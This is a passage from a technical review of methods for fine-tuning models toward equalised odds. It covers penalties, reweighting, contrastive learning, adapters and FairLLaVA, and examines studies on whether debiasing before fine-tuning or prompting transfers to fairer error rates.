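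The gap in the table below measures how much the share of people in each class whom the model classifies correctly differs between groups. It averages these differences across all classes using the root mean square, which gives large differences extra weight. With two classes, the gap covers both halves of equalised odds, because the share of sad tweets the model classifies correctly is 1 minus its false positive rate.

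| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: gap | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.1% | 40.2 | 82.2% | 16.7 |
| Three adversaries | 74.5% | 30.6 | 79.7% | 16.8 |
| Fixed weights for each cell | 76.2% | 14.7 | 76.2% | 8.6 |
| FairBatch | 75.8% | 15.4 | 81.8% | 10.8 |
| Loss-difference penalty | 75.0% | 10.8 | 81.5% | 12.8 |

On the tweets, the penalty produced the smallest gap, and accuracy also rose. The researchers suggest that debiasing discourages the model from relying on dialect. Much of the gain in accuracy probably comes from how they built the data. In the training data, 80% of the tweets in African American English were happy and 80% of those in Standard American English were sad, but the test data were balanced, so a model that ignored dialect would do better on the test. A lender whose future applicants resemble its past ones would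 probably not see the same gain.

FairBatch is an earlier method that changes how often training draws examples from each cell, depending on the current gap. On the biographies, it had a smaller gap and slightly higher accuracy than the penalty. But with 1,000 or fewer training tweets, it failed to learn a useful classifier, while the penalty still worked.

The researchers also tested each half of the penalty on its own. On the biographies, only raising the worse-off group's weight in each occupation cut the gap to 9.0, with an accuracy of 80.0%. Only lowering the better-off group's weight increased the gap to 19.2 and lowered accuracy to 76.7%. On the tweets, the full penalty left a smaller gap than either half. For a developer with many classes of very different sizes, raising the worse-off group's weight alone is therefore probably worth trying.

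### Contrastive learning within each outcome

The penalty and Zhang and colleagues' adversary both act on the model's predictions. *Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification* (Chi, Chang and colleagues, 2022) instead changes the representation Z. It trains all of BERT to reduce the conditional mutual information I(Z; G | Y), which measures how much Z reveals about a person's group G once the outcome Y is known. If this is zero, every classifier on Z meets equalised odds, for the reason given earlier.

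Calculating I(Z; G | Y) directly is impractical because Z consists of hundreds of numbers. Chi and colleagues therefore make an altered copy of each text, for example by swapping in synonyms or by translating it into another language and back. Let Z′ be the representation of the copy. They proved that I(Z; G | Y) differs by at most ε from

I(Z; Z′ | Y) − I(Z; Z′ | G, Y)

The first term is the information that the text and its copy share once the outcome is known. The second is the information they still share once the group is also known. The difference is the shared information that comes from the group.

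The result rests on an assumption. Given the outcome and the copy's representation, almost no uncertainty may remain about the original's representation:

H(Z | Z′, Y) ≤ ε

If the alterations change the representation in unpredictable ways, ε is large and the result says little.

Training uses two losses to make the first term small and the second large. Both are contrastive losses, which pull some pairs of representations together and push others apart. For text i, with representation z_i, the first loss is the average over all other texts j with the same outcome of

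−log [exp(z_i · z_j / τ) / Σ exp(z_i · z_k / τ)]

where the sum covers every other text k in the batch. The product z_i · z_j is large when the two representations are similar, and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes degrees of similarity. This loss pulls all surgeons' biographies together, men's and women's alike, and away from those of other occupations.

The second loss compares text i only with texts that share both its outcome and its group:

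−log [exp(z_i · z_i′ / τ) / Σ exp(z_i · z_k / τ)]

Here z_i′ is the altered copy of text i, and the sum covers the other texts k, including copies, with the same outcome and group. Suppose a batch contains two female surgeons' biographies and a copy of each. If the exponential for the first biography is 8 with its own copy and 1 with each of the other woman's two texts, the fraction is 8/10 and the loss is 0.22. If all three values were 8, the fraction would be 1/3 and the loss 1.10. (The method then divides by the number of texts in the sum.) Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the two women's biographies apart. Together, the losses break up clusters of women and of men within an occupation and mix the two groups.

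The version that worked best has two training stages. At each update in the first stage, the developer makes the copies, encodes the batch, and adjusts BERT to lower the first loss plus λ times the second. In the second stage, the developer freezes BERT and trains a classifier on Z with ordinary cross-entropy. The first stage requires the outcome and the group for every text, but the finished classifier doesn't need the group.

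A low total loss doesn't guarantee that I(Z; G | Y) is small, because the first loss corresponds to an upper bound on the first term only if similarity between representations reflects how likely one is to be an altered version of the other. The second loss does give a true lower bound on the second term.

Chi and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. The first, Jigsaw, contains online comments that the classifier labels as toxic or not. They used about 43,000 comments that mention race or ethnicity, and divided them by whether they mention black people. The groups therefore depend on whom a comment mentions, not on who wrote it. A false positive could lead a platform to remove a harmless comment because of its subject. The second dataset, Bias in Bios, has over 390,000 biographies. The equalised-odds gap was the sum of each group's distances from the overall true and false positive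 rates, and for the biographies it was also summed over all 28 occupations.

Chi and colleagues present these gaps only in charts. On both datasets, a larger λ reduced the gap but lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms. The two-stage method outperformed adversaries that received the true outcome. Those adversaries were unstable, especially on the biographies.

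The contrastive method's closest competitor was iterative null-space projection, which repeatedly finds a direction in Z that predicts the group and removes it. On the biographies, the two methods had similar trade-offs. On Jigsaw, the contrastive method had the smaller gap at F1 scores of about 0.58, and the projection did better at scores between 0.62 and 0.64. The projection was much more sensitive to how the researchers had trained BERT beforehand. It barely reduced the gap when they used the version of BERT from the last round of training.

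### Weighting the training examples

The simplest approach leaves the loss function and the model alone and gives each training example a weight. Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, give every person in group g with outcome y the weight

w(g, y) = (size of group g) / (number of people in group g with outcome y)

In the example of 200 applicants, everyone in group a gets a weight of 2. In group b, the 20 qualified people get 5 each and the 80 unqualified people get 1.25 each. The weights of the qualified people then add up to 100 in each group, as do those of the unqualified people. The developer calculates the weights in a single pass through data that records each person's outcome and group. Training then proceeds as usual, except that each person's loss is multiplied by their weight.

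Let u again be a group's average score for people with negative outcomes and v its average for people with positive outcomes. Logistic regression adjusts its scores until the weighted errors cancel out. Yu and colleagues assume this happens within each group separately. Without weights, each group's average score then equals its base rate, so ordinary training violates equalised odds whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, by the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. With FairBalance's weights, each group must instead satisfy u + v = 1. An imperfect model can do this with the same u and v in both groups, as equalised odds requires.

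Yu and colleagues derive two conditions from this argument. Equalised odds, measured by average scores, requires the weighted ratio of positive to negative outcomes to be the same in every group. If that ratio is also 1 to 1, u + v is the same in every group. This is sufficient for a weaker criterion, a zero average odds difference, which requires only that the sum of the true and false positive rates match across groups.

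The weaker criterion lets opposite gaps cancel. If u is 0.3 and v is 0.7 in group a, while u is 0.4 and v is 0.6 in group b, both sums are 1. But qualified people score 0.1 lower on average in group b than in group a, and unqualified people score 0.1 higher. FairBalance therefore removes an obstacle to equalised odds without guaranteeing it. Its scores are also not calibrated. If u were 0.3 and v were 0.7 in group b, the group's average score would be 0.38, almost twice its base rate of 0.2.

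The assumption about each group's errors holds for logistic regression if the model has a separate input for each group. It can fail if the model has inputs for sex and race but none for their combinations. This may explain why the average odds difference in scores stayed slightly above zero on the training data for three of the four datasets with two group attributes.

Yu and colleagues tested the weights with logistic regression on eight tabular datasets, using 30 random splits of each. They compared FairBalance with an older method, Reweighing, which gives every group the base rate of the whole population (35% in the running example). Reweighing meets the necessary condition but generally not the sufficient one. The table gives median results on new data for three of the datasets. The average odds gap is half the largest difference between groups in the sum of the two rates.

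| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Average odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, no weights | 85% | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Census income, Reweighing | 84% | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Census income, FairBalance | 81% | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| COMPAS, no weights | 67% | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| COMPAS, Reweighing | 67% | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| COMPAS, FairBalance | 66% | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Credit-card default, no weights | 81% | 0.04 | 0.06 |
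| Credit-card default, Reweighing | 81% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Credit-card default, FairBalance | 69% | 0.17 | 0.13 |

FairBalance worked well on the first two datasets, but on the third, accuracy fell by 12 percentage points and both gaps grew. The theory still held there, because the average odds gap in the scores fell from 0.08 to 0.01. But the theory concerns average scores, while customers are affected by decisions, and similar average scores can produce very different decisions at a cut-off of 0.5. Yu and colleagues recommend FairBalance overall, but Reweighing was clearly the better choice on the credit data, so a developer should compare both methods on the decisions the model will make.

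These experiments did not use pretrained models, but the earlier comparison on frozen BERT included almost the same kind of weights. Those weights produced the smallest gap on the biographies but lowered accuracy by six percentage points.

### Low-rank adapters when nobody holds both labels

Privacy rules may prevent a developer from seeing which demographic group anyone belongs to. In *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*, Kamalaruban, Anderson and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who has images labelled with outcomes and a compliance officer who has similar images labelled with groups. The two are not allowed to share their data or classifiers, but they can exchange adapters.

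An adapter is a small addition to a frozen model. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the model's weight matrix W₀ stays fixed, and training changes only two thin matrices whose product is added to W₀. A 768 by 768 weight matrix has nearly 590,000 numbers, while a rank-4 adapter for it has about 6,100.

The officer first trains an adapter to predict the group. Kamalaruban and colleagues then tried three ways of using such an adapter:

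- subtracting it from the model before training for the task;
- training it as an adversary, in alternation with the task adapter;
- adding a penalty that keeps the task adapter orthogonal to it, meaning that the two change the model in unrelated directions.

The printed formula for the orthogonality penalty appears to contain an error. It subtracts the identity matrix from the product of the two adapters, which would push the adapters to align. An orthogonality penalty should push their product towards zero.

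None of these methods conditions on the outcome, and none could in this scenario, because sorting images into the four cells requires both labels for the same image, which neither party has. The methods can only make the model rely less on group information in general. Kamalaruban and colleagues could measure the gaps below because their test images had both labels.

The experiments used an image model with 86 million parameters, fine-tuned on two collections of face photographs, with men and women as the groups. The table compares ordinary adapters with adapters trained using the orthogonality penalty and gives the gaps in percentage points.

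| Task | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 years old | 89.7% → 89.9% | 7.0 → 7.6 | 8.7 → 8.8 |
| Bald | 98.3% → 98.6% | 43.3 → 1.7 | 3.8 → 3.5 |
| Smiling | 93.0% → 93.2% | 4.2 → 4.2 | 0.6 → 0.3 |
| Wearing a hat | 98.5% → 98.6% | 2.8 → 1.2 | 0.9 → 0.8 |

The penalty's only large success was in predicting baldness, although Kamalaruban and colleagues conclude that it consistently reduces bias. The model labelled men as bald over 200 times as often as women, so the true positive rate for women probably depends on a few photographs. The penalty didn't help for age, where both gaps were substantial. The adversary reduced them to 5.7 and 6.4 points, but accuracy fell to 87.2%.

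### An equalised-odds penalty as a privacy defence

Fine-tuning for equalised odds may also have a use outside fairness. In a distribution inference attack, an outsider queries a model to learn about the make-up of its training data, such as the ratio of men to women. Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, proposes to defend against this by fine-tuning with the loss

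L = L_CE + λ × Δ_EO

where Δ_EO is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The developer starts with a model trained on one population, such as men only, and continues training on the other. Naidu mixes in some of the original data, equal to 20% of the new data, so that the model does not forget what it learned. Each update calculates both terms on the mixed data, which must have outcome and group labels, and adjusts the parameters to lower the total.

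Naidu's main theorem bounds the attacker's advantage above by Δ_EO × W. W measures how much each group's share of people with the same outcome differs between the two populations, and it is 1 when each population contains only one group. A model that met equalised odds exactly would have a Δ_EO of 0, so it would give the attacker no advantage.

The proof analyses the difference in selection rates between the two populations and assumes that positive outcomes are equally common in both. The theorem fails without this assumption, as the example of the 200 applicants shows. With groups a and b as the two populations, W is 1 and Δ_EO is 0, so the limit is zero, but the model selects 50% of one group and 32% of the other. A valid limit needs an extra term, the difference in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR, as in the earlier equation for selection rates.

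Naidu acknowledges part of this problem, noting that when base rates differ, a difference in accuracy can remain even if Δ_EO is zero, and uses this to explain weaker results on data about law students. But Naidu wrongly treats the difference in positive predictions as safely within the limit. The proof also compares one model's predictions on two populations, while a real attacker wants to know which of two populations a model was trained on.

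The experiments used the accuracy difference between groups as the attacker's signal. The table gives averages over ten runs, in percentage points.

| Data and groups | Equalised-odds gap | Accuracy difference |
|---|---|---|
| Californian income, men and women | 78.0 → 4.3 | 14.3 → 2.5 |
| Californian income, white and non-white | 78.6 → 5.5 | 15.3 → 3.7 |
| COMPAS, black and white | 37.5 → 15.4 | 2.0 → 3.4 |
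| German credit, men and women | 28.8 → 17.3 | 14.0 → 6.0 |
| Faces, white and non-white | 17.7 → 15.5 | 7.1 → 5.5 |
| Biographies, men and women | 9.1 → 8.3 | 5.2 → 0.9 |

The equalised-odds gap fell in every case, though it barely changed on the faces and biographies, which are closest to the usual uses of fine-tuning. The starting models had seen only one group, so some of the improvement may come from training on the other group. Naidu argues on theoretical grounds that the improvement comes from the penalty. The results also omit overall accuracy, so they don't show whether narrowing the gap reduced it.

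### Models that write free text

The outcome-conditioned methods above all need a recorded outcome for each example. When a model writes a medical report or answers a question, there is no single right label, because many texts may be equally good. Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model that writes reports on chest X-rays in *FairLLaVA*. They point out that such reports rarely mention a patient's sex or race, so looking for biased words reveals little. The model can still serve some patients worse than others, because X-rays contain enough information to predict race.

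FairLLaVA does not condition on outcomes. It removes information about age, sex and race from the model's hidden states, the numbers from which the model produces its text. Each update has two parts. First, a small classifier learns to predict the patient's group from the hidden states. Training then freezes the classifier and adjusts low-rank adapters, along with the layer that feeds the image into the language model, to lower the ordinary text loss and a second term:

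(average log-probability of each patient's group, given that patient's hidden state) − (the same average, given other patients' hidden states)

Suppose a batch contains one man and one woman, and the classifier gives each a 90% probability of belonging to the correct group. The term is then log 0.9 − log 0.1, or about 2.2. If the hidden states contain no information about gender and both probabilities are 50%, the term is zero.

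This term doesn't include the true findings, so it has the same target as an adversary given only the score. Suppose 50% of older patients and 20% of younger ones have fluid on the lungs. If the hidden states contained no information about age, the model would have to mention fluid equally often in both groups. It would miss cases among older patients, report false ones among younger patients, or both. The term competes with the text loss, which rewards accurate reports, so training only partly reaches this target.

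To evaluate the results, Bhosale and colleagues score each generated report by its similarity to a reference report. They average the scores for each group and take the difference between the best and worst groups. Their summary measure divides the overall score by 1 plus this difference, so an overall score of 0.40 and a difference of 0.05 give 0.38. The measure depends heavily on the scale. If the scores ran from 0 to 100 instead, the same model would get 40/6, or 6.7. Bhosale and colleagues report smaller differences between groups and better summary scores than earlier methods on two collections of chest X-rays and one of skin images.

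Equal similarity scores do not establish equalised odds, because a single score does not distinguish a missed disease from an invented one. A developer could get closer to equalised odds by extracting a list of findings from each reference report and treating each finding as a separate yes-or-no outcome. The true positive rate for fluid on the lungs would be the share of patients with fluid whose generated report mentions it, and the false positive rate would be the share of patients without fluid whose generated report mentions it. If the model mentioned fluid for 40 of the 50 older patients who have it and 12 of the 20 younger patients who have it, the true positive rate would be 80% for older patients and 60% for younger ones.

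The developer could then adapt FairLLaVA by giving its classifier the findings and comparing each patient only with others who have the same finding. Its target would become equalised odds for that finding, as happened when Zhang and colleagues gave their adversary the true outcome. This would be even easier with the skin images, because each already has one of seven diagnoses.

This approach depends on the extraction being equally reliable for every group, and it ignores anything the list leaves out, such as how certain the report sounds. Where no reference text exists, people can judge the quality of the texts, as in the earlier test of language models on résumés. A developer can also compare the model's answers to two requests that differ only in the person's group. This comparison needs no outcome. It works for a written request but not for an X-ray, because nobody can change only the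 patient's sex in the image.

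## Experiments comparing intervention before and during fine-tuning

The methods described above are all applied while a developer trains a model for a task. Many developers would find it easier to download a pretrained model from which someone else had already removed stereotypes, then fine-tune it as usual. The earlier impossibility results mean that such debiasing can't guarantee equalised odds for a task whose outcomes are unknown, but it could still narrow the gaps in error rates between groups. In most experiments it has narrowed them only slightly. The clearest exceptions are experiments in which the debiasing itself used labels from a similar task.

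### The bias transfer hypothesis

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested what they call the bias transfer hypothesis, the theory that stereotypes a model learns in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour on a specific task after fine-tuning. If it is right, removing stereotypes from one pretrained model would make many classifiers fine-tuned from it fairer.

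They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on two tasks. The first was the occupation task from the earlier experiments on BERT, with the pronouns removed from the biographies. For each occupation, they divided the true positive rate for people whose biographies had used "she" by the rate for those whose biographies had used "he". They also measured bias before fine-tuning, using how much more probability RoBERTa assigned to "she" than to "he" in sentences such as "she is a nurse".

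The second task was to label comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as toxic or not. For each of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim", the researchers compared the false positive rate among comments that mention the term with the overall rate. Before fine-tuning, they had RoBERTa fill in the blank in sentences about each identity and measured how negative its suggestions were.

The formula printed for the false positive measure doesn't match this description. In it, 1 stands for toxic, so the formula gives the share of toxic comments that the classifier misses, which is a false negative rate. The reported figures are probably based on false positive rates, though, because the measure rises when more of the training comments that mention a term are toxic. That should make false positives more common and false negatives rarer.

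Steed and colleagues tried four kinds of intervention:

- skipping pretraining, so that fine-tuning started from random parameters;
- adding random noise to the numbers that represent individual words in the pretrained model;
- applying SentDebias, a method that estimates which directions in those numbers carry gender or another attribute, and subtracts them;
- changing the fine-tuning data, either by discarding biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of "he" and "she", or by removing comments that mention identity terms.

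On the biographies, SentDebias reduced RoBERTa's pronoun preferences as intended, but the gaps after fine-tuning barely changed. The classifier remained 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she", no matter how strongly the researchers applied the method.

Skipping pretraining lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 80.4%, but the pattern of gaps across occupations stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.93. This is strong evidence against the hypothesis for this task, because a model with no pretraining can only have learned the gaps from the biographies. The charts show that the sizes of the gaps also barely changed, which the correlation alone can't show because it would equal 1 even if every gap had halved.

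Results on the comments were more mixed. Adding noise or skipping pretraining modestly reduced the median gap, but the largest gaps, such as the one for "gay", did not shrink and may have grown.

### How much the fine-tuning data explains

To separate the two sources of bias, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression to the results for the biographies:

log(TPR ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × (bias before fine-tuning) + β₂ × (share of "she" in the occupation) + adjustments for the model and the test sentence

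A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of "she" in the fine-tuning data was associated with a 6.5% higher ratio of true positive rates. Reducing the model's pronoun preference before fine-tuning by 0.3, about as much as SentDebias did for nurses, was associated with a ratio only 0.5% higher. For the unmodified model, this preference alone explained about 3% of the variation between occupations, and adding the share of "she" raised this to 50%.

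For the comments, they report that a 10-point rise in the share of a term's mentions that are toxic was associated with a 6.3% higher false positive rate, and a rise of one standard deviation in negative sentiment before fine-tuning with a 3.7% higher rate. They conclude that the fine-tuning data matters much more, but a 10-point rise and a one-standard-deviation rise are hard to compare without knowing how much the toxic share varies between terms.

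Two other results suggest that pretraining did matter for the comments. If the fine-tuning data explained the link between earlier and later bias, the coefficient on earlier bias should shrink once the regression includes the toxic share, but in the unmodified model it stayed at 0.57. When the researchers removed every comment mentioning an identity term from the fine-tuning data, the pretrained model still showed nearly the same pattern of gaps (a correlation of 0.93), while the pattern disappeared in a model without pretraining, so much of it must have come from pretraining.

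### Why rebalancing did so little

Rebalancing the biographies also did little to reduce the gaps, and the gaps with and without rebalancing had a correlation of 0.94. Steed and colleagues point out that including equal numbers of male and female nurses doesn't change the words used to describe them.

These experiments show that two simple repairs, one before fine-tuning and one to the fine-tuning data, can both fail. They did not include training with an equalised-odds constraint, so they don't show whether a penalty on differences between groups would also have failed. In the earlier comparison on frozen BERT, such a penalty narrowed the gap on biographies, and fixed weights for each combination of occupation and gender narrowed it further but reduced accuracy. The weights resemble rebalancing, but they probably also gave rare occupations as much influence as common ones, which could explain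 both the narrower gap and the lower accuracy.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated most of these experiments with BERT, and rebalancing failed again. They then removed from the biographies the 75 words whose representations were closest to those of "he" and "she", which reduced the gap in every occupation for the pretrained model. The title overstates the results, however, because removing identity terms from the Wikipedia comments again worked only without pretraining.

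### When the earlier step uses labels

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, also with RoBERTa. They first fine-tuned it on a labelled task with a fairness method. They then discarded the classifier and fine-tuned the rest of the model on a second task without a fairness method.

For hate speech, the first round penalised the model for relying on words such as "Muslim". The penalty was larger when deleting such a word changed the model's prediction more. For other tasks, the experiments used an adversary that didn't receive the true label, so it was not aimed at equalised odds.

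The table shows results on 77,000 artificial sentences that mention identity groups. The gap is the sum, over all the group terms, of the absolute difference between the false positive rate for sentences with that term and the overall rate. Gab is a social network, and Stormfront is a white supremacist forum.

| First task → second task | No first round | First round without mitigation | First round with mitigation | Mitigation on the second task itself |
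|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the Gab posts → the other half | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Mitigation clearly carried over when both rounds of training used the same kind of data. In transfers between the two sites, most of the improvement came from the extra training on hate speech, whether or not it included mitigation. From Stormfront to Gab, for instance, mitigation lowered the gap by a further 1.8, less than the variation between runs. Mitigating on the second task was much more effective in all three cases, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not match it.

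The one exception was a dataset of offensive tweets, on which direct mitigation made the classifier flag more ordinary tweets in African American English. A first round of training with an adversary on another set of tweets raised the share of these ordinary tweets that the classifier correctly did not flag from 78.8% to 81.2%.

When the task changed completely, mitigating bias in the first round of training helped, but skipping that round worked better. Jin and colleagues first trained a model to predict occupations, then to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The difference in performance between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 8.0 points with no first round, 10.5 after an ordinary first round and 9.3 after a mitigated one.

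This pattern suggests that the labels explain much of the disagreement with Steed and colleagues. The first round on hate speech trained the model to avoid the same mistake that the researchers counted after the second round, whereas SentDebias used no information about which comments were toxic or which errors would matter. Madras and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they trained on one health outcome and then predicted insurance claims. None of these studies compared labelled and unlabelled repairs on the same pair of tasks, so this explanation remains an inference.

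Jin and colleagues also looked at why the effect survives a second round of training. After mitigation, the model relied less on group terms, and the gradient of that reliance was small, so the second round tended not to restore it. Freezing the repaired model usually made the results worse. On the tweets, it lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 83.3% and the share of ordinary tweets not flagged from 81.2% to 64.8%.

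A pretrained model meant for general use would need several such repairs at once, and these don't combine reliably. Training on Gab posts and tweets together reduced both kinds of bias later, but training on Stormfront and tweets together worked less well for hate speech than training on Stormfront alone.

### Hidden gender information

One reason debiasing without labels may fail is that it leaves the information in place. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) tested three methods on large versions of BERT and the more compact ALBERT. The first was SentDebias. The second trained the model to represent stereotyped words, such as "nurse", as unrelated to gendered words, such as "she". The third pretrained the model on text that included a gender-swapped copy of each example.

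They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the representations of words like "she" and "woman" from those of words like "he" and "man", then tested whether it could predict the gender associated with occupations and other stereotyped words. After SentDebias, its predictions on ALBERT were much less confident but almost as accurate as before. A later classifier can still separate the groups if the probability falls from 90% to 51%, even though a measure of association would show a large improvement.

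None of the three methods significantly reduced the gap in true positive rates on its own, either on biographies or on toxic comments. Removing gendered words and names from the fine-tuning data, or adding copies with the genders swapped, worked better. Swapping genders in both the pretraining and fine-tuning data produced the smallest gaps, so intervening on the pretrained model still helped when the developer also changed the fine-tuning data.

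SentDebias did significantly improve another measure, how much a prediction changes when someone swaps the gendered words in a test example. A method can therefore make a classifier less sensitive to the word "she" while leaving it worse at recognising female surgeons.

Tokpo and colleagues also criticise how Steed and colleagues measured bias before fine-tuning. They argue that SentDebias changes the model's output but not its internal associations, so the pronoun test will show low bias whether or not the stereotypes remain. If they are right, the surgeon result may partly show that SentDebias never removed the bias. The criticism doesn't apply to the models without pretraining, which had no stereotypes to remove and still developed the same gaps.

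### Images

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, found that bias can transfer in image models, but modest changes to the fine-tuning data can correct it. They built a biased starting model by training it to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, then fine-tuned it on 1,024 images to recognise each of 11 attributes. The gap in false positive rates was larger than with less biased starting models for four attributes, including blond hair and bags under the eyes, but not for the other seven.

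Transfer was more likely when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender, when it was harder to see than gender, and when there were few training images. With enough images, the starting model no longer mattered. For earrings this took about 512 images, and for bags under the eyes about 4,096.

To correct the bias, they changed the share of women among the training images that showed an attribute. They left the test images unchanged, and women made up 20% of the people in those images with bags under their eyes. The table gives results for one widely used pretrained model. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

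| Share of women among positive training images | AUC | Excess false positive rate for men, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 |

This required collecting new images. Reweighting the existing images to imitate a 40% share was less effective, reducing the gap from 45 points to 17.

It is not obvious why this worked when rebalancing the biographies did not. In these photographs, the researchers had created a strong link between one attribute and gender, and changing the training data weakened that link. The biographies had already had their pronouns removed, and the remaining differences were in how people describe men's and women's careers. The image experiments measured only false positives, while equalised odds also covers true positives, and they used one fairly small type of network.

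### Current language models

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah et al., 2025) tested the much newer models Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3, with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. Its method uses questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Training lowers the probability of the stereotypical answer, raises that of the other, and penalises the squared difference between the two probabilities. Another term in the training loss keeps the model's answers to neutral questions close to the original model's.

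The difference in probability between the two answers fell by 85% to 93%. The researchers then fine-tuned each model with low-rank adapters, without any fairness method, to predict employment, income or credit risk from descriptions of people. The table shows the equalised-odds gaps between men and women, first for ordinary models and then for repaired ones.

| Model | Employment | Income | German credit |
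|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.275 → 0.265 | 0.300 → 0.280 | 0.130 → 0.240 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.258 → 0.244 | 0.315 → 0.280 | 0.221 → 0.167 |
| Phi-3 | 0.318 → 0.288 | 0.399 → 0.362 | 0.214 → 0.109 |

Eight of the nine gaps fell, and the improvement across all the tests was statistically significant, so the repair transferred. But the gaps on employment and income fell by only 4% to 11%, even though the repair had removed most of the measured stereotype. The credit dataset is small, which may be why its gaps did anything from halve to nearly double.

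Adding a second step after fine-tuning, in which the model reconsiders its answer with bias in mind, reduced Llama's gaps to 0.159 on employment and 0.229 on income but raised Phi-3's employment gap to 0.443. Arzaghi and colleagues did not compare their repair with a method that conditions on the outcome. Zhang and colleagues' adversary conditions on the outcome and nearly closed the gaps on census income data, but their model was much simpler and its gaps were smaller to begin with.

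Fine-tuning can also make a model more biased. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) examined models that match people to jobs. Training a base model to imitate another model's outputs increased bias on two benchmarks, while training the same base model to classify matches as relevant or not produced no detectable change. These benchmarks measure stereotypes, so the result may not apply to error rates.

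### Models adapted by prompting

Many organisations now adapt a model only by prompting it, often because they lack the computing power, the data or access to the parameters, so they have no fine-tuning stage at which to intervene. Mackraz and colleagues tested the bias transfer hypothesis in this setting in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024). They found a strong correlation between a model's bias before and after prompting, even when the prompt told it to be fair.

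The follow-up by Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), *Bias after Prompting*, tested versions of Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral. The models chose which person a pronoun referred to in sentences that mentioned two occupations. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers measured how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was male. They measured this first from the probabilities the model gave to each continuation, and then with an explicit multiple-choice prompt. The two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 for every model.

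Such a high correlation is not very surprising, since both tests used the same parameters and the same kind of sentences. It also does not reflect large improvements in accuracy. Some of the sentences have only one correct reading, so accuracy on them is close to a true positive rate. The smaller Llama model was right on 94.4% of the stereotypical sentences and 66.8% of the anti-stereotypical ones without a prompt, and on 98.4% and 91.5% with one. The gap fell from 28 points to 7, while the pattern across occupations stayed the same.

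No prompting strategy for reducing bias worked consistently across models and groups. Asking the smaller Llama model to reconsider its answers increased its average bias from 27.8% to between 28.5% and 29.6%. Telling it that most people in an occupation were of the less stereotypical sex lowered the figure to 9.3% and slightly improved accuracy. Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that developers should build fairer pretrained models. This is reasonable advice for this setting, but they measured correlations and did not show that changing the pretrained model would change the prompted one.

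An organisation that has recorded outcomes may do better to fine-tune a model than to prompt one. Li and colleagues found fine-tuned models significantly fairer than prompted ones in 72.2% of tests, with accuracy 11.2% higher. Adjusting the training data for fairness before fine-tuning improved the results further.

### The stage in between

After pretraining, most models that people prompt have also been trained to follow instructions and behave acceptably, which is called post-training or alignment. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared ten models before and after this stage, as part of a study of 29 models and 177 occupations. They created candidates with known qualifications and varied only the stated sex, race or disability.

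After post-training, models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In the matched pairs, post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disability.

A developer who audited only the pretrained model would have missed most of this. But the pretrained models had small gaps partly because their choices were almost unrelated to the candidates' qualifications. The study compares selection rates among identical candidates, which is similar to equal opportunity, but it can't measure error rates because it has no record of who would have done the job well.

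The direction of such gaps can change between model versions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on pairs of applications that differed in the applicant's name. Among OpenAI's models, one from 2023 favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points, those from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and those from 2026 showed no detectable gap. The paper suggests that changes in post-training are responsible but did not test this. An employer that relies on a prompt would have to repeat its audit whenever the supplier replaced the model.

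## Experiments on new data and against threshold adjustment

A developer who has fine-tuned a model for equalised odds still has to check that the gap in error rates between groups stays small for people outside the training data, because there is good evidence that it can grow. Researchers disagree about whether the developer could have closed the gap more easily by leaving the model alone and changing its decision thresholds.

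### A gap that closes only in training

A large neural network can often fit every label in its training data. Its equalised-odds gap on those data is then zero, so any penalty based on the gap is also zero and has no effect on the parameters. Among new applicants, the same network might correctly identify 90% of the qualified people in group a but only 60% of those in group b, and nothing in training would have revealed this difference. A penalty on differences in loss fails in the same way, because the loss on every training example is close to zero.

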